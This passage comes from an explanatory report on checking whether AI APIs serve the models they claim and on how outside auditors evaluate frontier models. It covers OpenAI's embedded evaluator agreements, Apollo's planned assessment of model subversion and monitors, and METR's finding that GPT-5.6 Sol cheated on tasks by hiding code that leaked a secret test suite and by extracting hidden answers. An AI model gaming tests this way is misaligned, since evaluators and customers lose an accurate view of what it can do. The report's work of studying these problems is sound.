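Random reshuffling again shows how large *S* would be by chance.

Most APIs do not return these numbers. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Providers can also obstruct the method by setting a minimum output length, which makes each check more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

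A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the first word of each answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that tiny rounding differences can tip the choice either way, even at temperature 0. To find them, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps about five that produce more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each as a reference. To check for a change later, the tester sends each prompt three more times. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears.

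Three answers to one prompt are not enough to show that the model has changed. If both tokens are equally likely, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

To compare methods, the researchers made hundreds of slightly altered copies of small open models. The accuracy in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher alarm score to an altered copy than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The last row comes from the 2026 study, which used a somewhat different set of models and changes.

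| Method | What the tester needs | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Accuracy on small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | Text and correct answers | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text and a reference sample | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability of one token | Token probabilities and earlier readings | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | First word of the answer, low temperature and earlier readings | $2.20 | 0.90 |

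The log-probability method is more than 2,000 times cheaper than the benchmark and better at finding the smallest changes, though it is not clearly more accurate overall because their confidence intervals overlap. It could reliably detect the removal of 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the benchmark needed about 6% to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. Model Equality Testing scored low because the test was built around tiny alterations, but customers may care more about larger ones, which it detects well.

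An auditor can use these methods to check whether a test result still applies to a live service. While testing version B, the auditor also takes log-probability or border-input readings from the same endpoint. If readings taken a month later match, the result probably still applies. The auditor has to take the first readings during the test, because later ones might come from a different system.

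### What 189 endpoints revealed

In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues used the log-probability method to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers. They queried the endpoints hourly for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints from seven providers.

The study raised an alarm only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This threshold is much higher than in the laboratory, where the method could detect a single step of retraining, so the study may well have missed smaller changes.

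Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. The published weights of these models do not change, but each company that serves them chooses its own compression, software and chips. Open-weight models also seem to have made up most of the sample, since OpenAI, xAI and Azure together accounted for a fifth of the endpoints.

The number of suspected changes varied widely by provider. Fireworks had nine at 14 endpoints, Chutes had 11 at 71, and OpenAI had none at 19. The OpenAI result is encouraging for customers who use its dated snapshots, but it is based on a combined 6.9 years of observation, which does not rule out a rate as high as one detectable change per endpoint about every two years.

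Nobody outside the providers could confirm that the suspected changes were real. In June and July 2025 the researchers had asked some providers about earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

The border-input study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One of these is better confirmed, because Together AI's public changelog explains it. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. A customer who had requested the exact version and had not read the changelog could have received answers from the new model without knowing it.

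All the endpoints in that study were cheap, so the leading models may be harder to monitor. The researchers found at least one border input at 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method failed completely on two models at Amazon Bedrock, where the API hides the model's reasoning and therefore the first token it produces.

### What an alarm cannot show

An alarm shows that an endpoint's outputs have shifted, but not whether users are worse off. At one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of difference was only moderately linked to a model's accuracy on programming problems, explaining about 39% of the variation. To find out whether a change did harm, the tester has to run quality or safety tests after the alarm.

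An alarm also doesn't identify what changed. New weights, an edited system prompt, a different chip and a misconfigured server can all shift the same probabilities. The researchers argue that the cause matters less than it might seem, because any lasting shift can break a customer's product or make research impossible to reproduce. That is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to retest, but an auditor who wants to accuse a provider of swapping a model needs evidence that the model itself changed.

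Motive is harder still to establish from outside. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* (2026) reports that users accused Anthropic in April 2026 of secretly lowering Claude's default reasoning effort, and that some blamed a chip shortage. Anthropic had lowered the setting, but it says it did so openly and to shorten waits. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) reports that the company now faces a class action alleging that it wrongfully degraded its paid plans that spring. This opinion piece describes all three of Anthropic's changes as intentional, although one was a bug. The court can ask for internal records that would show who made each decision.

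A model can also change without triggering an alarm. For example, a method that checks only the first token could miss a change that makes the model end its answers sooner.

### Resellers and mixed traffic

The incentive to swap models is strongest among resellers, who can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three popular ones. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through all three resellers.

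The researchers also sent questions designed to tell known models apart and compared the answers with a library of "fingerprints". Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this check. A failure doesn't identify what was running, so the researchers treat it as evidence of substitution only if the answers match a specific other model, and even then not as proof. They did not tell the resellers about the audit, because the resellers might have changed what they served.

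A cheaper check uses the fact that when models are asked to pick a number, a letter or a colour at random, each tends to give certain answers more often, and these differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five such questions repeatedly and compare the distribution of answers with that from a trusted endpoint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. In tests on 16 models, the method detected most complete substitutions.

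Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a reseller sends a share *π* of requests to a substitute, the frequency of each answer becomes a weighted average:

*P*<sub>observed</sub> = (1 − *π*)*P*<sub>advertised</sub> + *πP*<sub>substitute</sub>.

Suppose the advertised model picks 7 in 60% of its answers and the substitute does so in 20%. If the reseller diverts a quarter of requests, the tester will see 7 about 50% of the time. With 50 answers, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so this question alone cannot reliably reveal the 10-point drop. Miao and colleagues estimated *π* from more data, but only in simulations where the reseller diverted a constant share of requests.

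A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test. Few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour or ask for a random colour 50 times, so the reseller could pass those requests to the genuine model and send everything else to another. Testers can make this harder by using an ordinary customer account and mixing in prompts that resemble normal work. Honest resellers can also trigger false alarms. Miao and colleagues found that adding a system prompt or changing a setting sometimes made the genuine model fail.

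Providers may also use a lighter model only when demand is high. The 2025 monitoring rule compared one full day with the next, so it would probably miss a switch that happened every afternoon. A tester who suspects such a switch should compare busy hours with quiet hours.

### What a business customer can do

A business customer should first pin a version by requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias. This prevents most surprises from new weights, but the serving software can still change, and the Mistral case shows that a provider can redirect even an exact name. Buying directly from the developer or through a documented cloud service removes one party that might swap the model. The customer should also subscribe to the provider's changelog and note the snapshot's retirement date.

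Providers eventually retire every pinned version, so the customer will have to switch. Panin cites a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner in which 58.8% of prompt-model combinations lost accuracy after an API update, and seven in ten of those losses were larger than 5 percentage points. A customer should therefore test its own prompts on the new version while the old one is still available.

Chishti and colleagues propose a routine for this. If the new version falls below the customer's limit in any area of risk, a "compatibility gate" blocks the update and someone reviews it. The customer can then rewrite its prompts, change the workflow around the model or switch to a fallback, but must rerun the tests before going ahead.

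The researchers have tested much less than the whole routine. Their small manual trial found differences between Claude models, but many of the comparisons were between products that customers choose deliberately, such as Haiku and Opus, rather than between successive updates of one model. They report no case of a gate stopping an update in a working product. They also leave open how to choose prompts that cover the important risks and how many runs are enough.

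If a new version breaks the required format in 5% of cases, a test of 20 independent prompts will miss the fault 36% of the time, and a test of 60 will miss it about 5% of the time. For a billing system, where one malformed answer can charge the wrong person, the customer would want several hundred prompts and a separate program that checks the format of every live answer.

To catch silent changes, a customer can run a cheap log-probability or border-input check every hour and its more expensive regression suite only after an alarm. It can also run a small sample of the suite every day in case the hourly check misses something. A customer whose provider hides both probabilities and reasoning will have to rely on the daily sample. It should save the answers with their dates so that it has something to compare when users complain.

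Many companies install a gateway, software that sends each request to one of several providers and switches to a fallback, a second model or provider, when one returns an error. techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that the gateway counts a poor answer as a success, so it never switches when quality declines. Companies also need to make the gateway switch when their own quality tests fail.

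The fallback must also keep working during the failure it is meant to cover. On 25 October 2026, an incident at Anthropic affected five Claude models at once for half an hour, so switching from Opus to Sonnet on the same API might not have helped. Serving the same model through another company's cloud is safer. For example, two of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 never reached Amazon's service. A different developer's model is more independent but will respond differently to the same prompts, so it has to pass the full regression suite before anyone relies on it.

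The gateway adds a risk because it holds the keys to every provider. On 21 October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the widely used gateway LiteLLM that stole such keys. A customer should pin and check the gateway's version as carefully as the model's, and be able to replace all its keys quickly.

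## Agreeing with outside auditors on claims, access and publication

A customer who can only send prompts to an API cannot find out how the developer trained version B, which tests it failed during development, or what it did when employees used it before release. An auditor can investigate these things only if the developer agrees, and their agreement determines what the auditor can find and how much the public will learn. They should settle the terms before the first test, because once there are results, each side will know which terms favor it.

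Some audits need no agreement with the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen models that involved neither developer. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so METR did not need permission to test them. But an auditor who works this way can't read training records or question the developer's engineers.

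### What to settle before an audit

The parties should agree on the claim first, because it determines what access and how much time the auditor needs. In November 2025, OpenAI described outside assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims or provide more evidence for them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's claims, which makes it clearer that an audit can go against the company. An auditor can falsify a claim only if it is precise, such as "B's rate of safe answers is less than 2 points below A's on prompts of an agreed kind" rather than "B is safe."

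The parties also need to agree which versions and dates the audit covers. Evaluators often used to receive only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testing only the final checkpoint also misses any harm an unreleased model does while employees are using it, and the company's monitoring and procedures, which partly determine that risk. When auditors do test a checkpoint, their report needs to explain clearly how it relates to the released model, which SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 did not do.

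Too little time can weaken an audit even when the access is good. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site, then were invited back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The three had at most 18 working days between them. Apollo's team of six will have four months at OpenAI, or more than 500 working days if everyone works full time.

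The computing budget matters in a similar way. If B is truly 1 point worse than A, the auditor needs the roughly 5,100 prompts calculated earlier, and both versions have to answer each one, for a total of about 10,200 answers. A developer that pays for only 1,000 prompts will probably get an inconclusive audit.

An agreement for the invented example might look like this:

| Term | Agreed for the audit of version B |
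|---|---|
| Claim | B's rate of safe answers is less than 2 points below A's on new prompts of an agreed kind |
| Versions and period | A and B with their current system prompts, identified by hashes; tests from 23 November to 11 December 2026 |
| Access | Both versions with filters on and off; all the developer's earlier safety results for B, including failures |
| Compute | Up to 12,000 answers from each version |
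| Staff | Private interviews with anyone who worked on B's training or tests |
| Redaction | Only for security, privacy and trade secrets; the developer has ten working days, and the report marks each cut |
| Publication | Within 45 days of the last test, whatever the result |
| Fixes | The auditor reruns failed tests on the repaired version, with new prompts, before the report calls a fault fixed |
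| Disputes | A person named in advance decides within five working days; the report states any disagreement that remains |
| Payment | A fixed fee that does not depend on the findings |

Three weeks is enough for this claim because the auditor only has to compare two versions on one kind of prompt. To confirm that nothing had gone wrong during B's training, the auditor would need far more time and access.

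### Access levels and assurance levels

The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice. In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed three access levels to clarify the term. They considered what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The last column below applies the levels to version B.

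| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the auditor could conclude about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the auditor sends prompts and reads answers | Minimal | B answered a certain share of these prompts unsafely; other methods might bring out more failures |
| AL2 | Grey-box: a partial view of the model's workings, such as token probabilities | Substantial | More searching tests gave a similar result, and it fits what the developer disclosed about training |
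| AL3 | White-box: the weights and the calculations inside the model | Comprehensive | The auditor also looked for the problem inside the model, so a hidden one is less likely |

Auditors do not always need a higher level of access. An auditor can count formatting errors with black-box access, but needs access to the model's internals to suppress B's awareness of being tested.

These levels describe what an auditor can examine, but not how far a reader can trust the conclusion. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which run from AAL-1 to AAL-4, deal with that:

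- **AAL-1** is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The auditor still takes much of the developer's information on trust, so the conclusion might be that B met the claim during the test period if that information was accurate.
- **AAL-2** involves a deeper investigation that relies less on the company's own statements. The auditor could also reach a conclusion about how the company tested and approved B.
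- **AAL-3** requires access over a much longer period, so that the auditor can consider it unlikely that the company has hidden something important.
- **AAL-4** is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Governments that do not trust each other could rely on it in a treaty.

Extensive access to a model does not guarantee a high level of assurance. An auditor who has the weights for two days, on a computer the developer prepared, has white-box access but little protection against deception. Brundage and colleagues think even the best current assessments of AI companies lack features that are standard in other industries.

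### Apollo's four claims

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It published protocols with them covering the scope of the work, a secure place to do it, disputes, interviews, conflicts of interest and publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most clearly defined of the four projects. Apollo will investigate subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment, the controls on it, or those of its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

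- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors or people could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will work in two stages and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo will receive records of reinforcement learning (training driven by reward signals), including the rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo can also send its own prompts to intermediate checkpoints.

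This material lets Apollo test an explanation that outsiders could only guess at. A model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down might have no tendency to resist, or its developer might have trained it for that kind of test. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, argued that only access to material such as training data can show which is true.

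The claim about internal use is the hardest to confirm because a single attempt would disprove it. Suppose employees had a million sessions with a model, and Apollo read 3,000 chosen at random and found no attempt at subversion. By the 3/*n* rule for failures not seen in a test, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 sessions. If Apollo's reviewers recognised only half of the attempts they read, the limit would double to 2,000. Apollo could instead search all million sessions with automated monitors, but then the result would depend on whether the monitors can detect subversion, which is the subject of the fourth claim. It would make sense to test the monitors first, on examples the auditors had planted.

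OpenAI's limits on access also narrow what Apollo can conclude. UA.News reports that the access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. If Apollo finds no subversion in the agreed period, some could still have occurred the month before. OpenAI can also withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, though it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

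The scope seems to have become a problem after the work was announced. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, as saying that OpenAI saw the pilot as an assessment of only part of one model's training. If EconoTimes, a minor outlet, is right, Apollo may be able to say something about that part of training but little about the claim on internal use.

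### Publishing what employees say

Apollo's researchers can talk to some OpenAI employees. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, they can publish what they hear only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells the auditor of version B that an early version failed a test of how it advises people in distress, and that the team then replaced the test. The auditor asks for the test records. If they show the failed run and the replacement, the auditor no longer needs to rely on the engineer's word. If the records are missing, the auditor asks the developer to attest to what happened. If the developer refuses, the report can state that the developer declined to confirm information about how it tested B.

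There are good reasons for such a rule. An employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and an attestation lets the company correct mistakes. It also commits the company to a definite statement, which would be harder to disown later than an engineer's remark. And independent evidence is usually better than an interview.

But the rule gives the developer control over unwritten evidence. If the engineer's team discussed the replacement only in person, the developer can keep the account out of the report by refusing to attest to it. Readers would not know whether it refused because the account was wrong, confidential or embarrassing. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to answer within a week or two and to choose from a short list of reasons if it refuses.

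The rule also depends on which employees the auditor can meet. OpenAI selects them, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees are unlikely to raise confidential concerns on those terms.

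### Redactions and out-of-date findings

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence that supports a conclusion. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A reader may therefore learn that Apollo rejected a claim without seeing the evidence that persuaded it. This is less useful than a full report, but much better than a report that doesn't disclose its redactions.

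Earlier outside evaluators of OpenAI's models had less freedom. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and listed what it had received, including the final checkpoint, a version without some of its safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. The list helps readers judge the evaluation, but because OpenAI had to approve the report, they can't rule out that the company influenced what METR wrote.

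Disclosure was also limited when the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, in a pilot at the company from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, although they could in some previous work. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

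The pilot also shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. METR and Redwood judged the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. They published their summary three months later, on 22 October. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the problems that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so readers in October had only OpenAI's word about the current system.

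Such a delay is sometimes reasonable, because publishing a security fault before the company has fixed it would help attackers. The first page of the report should still give the date of the system it describes. The agreement should also reserve time for the auditor to test the fixes. In the pilot, the auditor could have repeated the relevant tests on the October system and added a few variations, in case OpenAI had blocked only the examples in the report.

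### What METR, Transluce and Goodfire agreed to

The other three assessors have different tasks and different amounts of freedom. The table compares them with Apollo.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Notable term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and staff | It can report refusals and explain the effect of redactions |
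| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | It sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Its subject is the tests, so it may not reach a verdict on a model |
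| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish what it learns |

METR's task is the most open-ended. Within the selected run and the agreed access, METR can decide what to look for, change direction after an early result, and design new experiments. It is therefore better placed than Apollo to find a problem that nobody had thought of. The advantage of Apollo's fixed claims is that readers will know in advance what question Apollo has to answer in each report.

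OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a new assessment of OpenAI's monitors. But Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the alignment assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR wrote that independent researchers should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. A single run, even the largest, can't show how models behave in other runs.

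Transluce's work could be valuable for anyone who judges updates, since it may reveal what OpenAI's regular tests miss.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. According to ITPro, it will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he has a point. The work may make the models safer, but hiring specialists to improve a product is not the same as arranging an audit of it. Goodfire's findings would count as audit evidence only if Goodfire judged a stated claim and could publish an unfavourable answer.

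### Critics, OpenAI's reply and the minimum conditions

In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. In the NPR report that Boise State Public Radio carried, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help an evaluator find blind spots. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages.

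Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and was one of three safety employees the company had recently fired. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees instead of being hired for a specific job. The assessors seem to share some of these doubts. EconoTimes reports that Apollo considered the terms too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and that Transluce said its pilot did not provide employee-level access.

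OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. OpenAI also has a legitimate worry about secrets. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear evaluators could carry confidential information to rivals. In the METR and Redwood pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the computers the researchers used never left the building.

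These are reasonable arguments for starting with a limited pilot, but they do not show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. In its announcement, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, which is less than Altman promised. Security concerns might justify keeping an auditor's notes on OpenAI's premises. They are a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which employees the auditor may question, since those employees already know the secrets and the auditor is bound by confidentiality rules.

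How much the restrictions matter depends on the claim. An auditor comparing version B's error rate with A's doesn't need access to Slack, but one checking whether staff had doubts about B would want to read their messages to one another. For example, an auditor who received only the evaluation scores for the April 2025 GPT-4o update would have missed the testers' unease.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions. The November agreements meet some of these better than others.

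The letter calls for evaluators that are independent of the company, control what they write and have no other significant business with it. Apollo, METR and Transluce appear to fit this better than Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The letter also calls for companies to use several organisations with different expertise and to let them report disagreements. OpenAI has chosen four but given each a different task. Readers will rarely see two of them judge the same evidence, so a disagreement may never be revealed.

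On transparency, the letter allows redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, if the process has a time limit. It also calls for evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board. Apollo's right to explain its limits and report refusals meets much of the transparency condition. OpenAI's right to remove "confidential" evidence could go beyond the letter's list, because a company can treat almost any internal document as confidential.

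The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. OpenAI's promise not to redact unfavourable findings helps, but an evaluator may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Paying in advance into a fund that the developer does not control would reduce that worry.

OpenAI's terms clearly fail the remaining condition, access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees. The letter defines this as access to the same relevant systems, data and premises as senior staff doing similar risk assessments, along with candid private conversations. It allows exceptions for customers' data. OpenAI's list of pre-approved employees is incompatible with this standard.

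The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. They are not neutral, because evaluators gain work and influence if companies accept these conditions. But the conditions on independence and payment also restrict evaluators, which makes the letter more credible than a simple request for access.

### Anthropic and Google

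Anthropic promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did. It had already worked with outside evaluators, and METR lists its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership. METR has also investigated how quickly Anthropic's capabilities are advancing. Both projects show that Anthropic gives outsiders some access, but a partnership could range from API access to months inside the company. Readers would need terms as specific as Apollo's to know whether Anthropic has kept its promise.

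Google has made a less definite public commitment. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among company leaders' statements in favour of embedding outside evaluators. In November, TecnoAndroid wrote that OpenAI appeared to be the first company to put the idea into practice.

### What encourages or regulates outside audits

OpenAI connects its agreements with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed under the Accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The Accord is voluntary, so an auditor cannot sue for access under it. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements may well satisfy the Accord even though they do not meet Altman's earlier pledge. This is possible because a company could arrange an independent assessment without giving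 anyone employee-like access.

A California law, SB 53, puts some pressure on large developers to use outside evaluators by requiring them to disclose how far third parties were involved in their risk assessments. A developer that used none can still comply, but it has to say so publicly.

The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. This could help developers and the public find out who is behind an audit. The bill would not require developers to hire an auditor, and enrolment alone would not give an auditor access to models, training records or employees.

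## Where developers and auditors read the same result differently

An auditor with good access can still disagree with the developer about what a test result means. Often neither has made a mistake. They may be asking different questions, or they may disagree about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. They need to work out what they disagree about, because more testing resolves only some disputes.

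### Whether cheating counts as success

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, code that Sol hid in its intermediate submissions revealed information about a secret test suite. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

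METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | What the figure describes | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | Tasks that Sol completes within the rules | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count it as success | Tasks that Sol passes by any means | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the test's reliable range |
| Leave it out | Only the attempts in which METR detected no cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

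If METR counts cheating as success, Sol fails too few of the long tasks to estimate the task length at which it starts to fail. If METR leaves the cheating out, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible because a program that passes its tests by copying a hidden answer is useless to a customer. But the rule can understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. Finding a hole in a test environment also takes some of the same skill as breaking into a company's network, so an auditor of dangerous capabilities would not want to score it as zero. Leaving out the attempts where Sol cheated also distorts the result if those were mostly the tasks it found hardest.

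METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depended so heavily on which attempts it identified as cheating and how it treated them. Even Sol's ranking depends on those choices. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

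METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that Sol does not reach even the High threshold, one level below Critical. METR's conclusion is compatible with that claim but does not confirm it.

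A rerun could narrow the range. METR believes prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The parties could close the loopholes, state clearly which methods they forbid, and give Sol the same tasks again. If Sol solved them, that would show the first test had underestimated it. Human review also helps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers disqualified successes achieved by exploiting the test. Those two estimates differ by roughly a factor of two, whereas Sol's highest figure is more than 20 times its lowest.

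### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules and goals players have to work out. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

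Astra's 62.7% can be compared with the scores of other companies' models, which were tested under the same minimal conditions. The 99.9% measures its performance with memory features that OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize published both scores, with the cost at each level of reasoning effort, and said it was not claiming Astra was AGI (artificial general intelligence). On its launch page, OpenAI said Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and noted in a footnote that it had used its own harness.

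OpenAI had argued for those memory features five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. ChatGPT and Codex use the same two settings, so OpenAI has a good case that its harness is closer to what its customers get.

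ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness. If every developer uses its own, a higher score may come from better software around the model rather than a better model. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built a harness that let Claude Opus 5 clear every level, up from a score of 30.2%.

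The comparison with Sol, the previous model, was the misleading part. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, acknowledges that its launch coverage repeated both figures without a caveat. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Measuring how much Astra improves on Sol with OpenAI's memory features would require running Sol with them on the same games. OpenAI's figure of 38.3% can't be used for this because it comes from the public games, while Astra's scores come from a set that ARC Prize does not publish in full.

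ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, labelled, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses. That resolves most of the dispute, since the two organisations never disagreed about either number. A developer that updates a model and its harness together should run both versions of the model in both harnesses, as it would when replacing a test, to see how much of the improvement customers could have had from the new harness alone.

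### Who has to prove what

The first test of version B established neither a regression nor non-inferiority. Testing on more prompts might settle the matter, but someone has to decide whether to release B in the meantime. One rule lets the developer release B unless somebody shows that it is worse than A, while the other keeps A in place until the developer shows that B is good enough.

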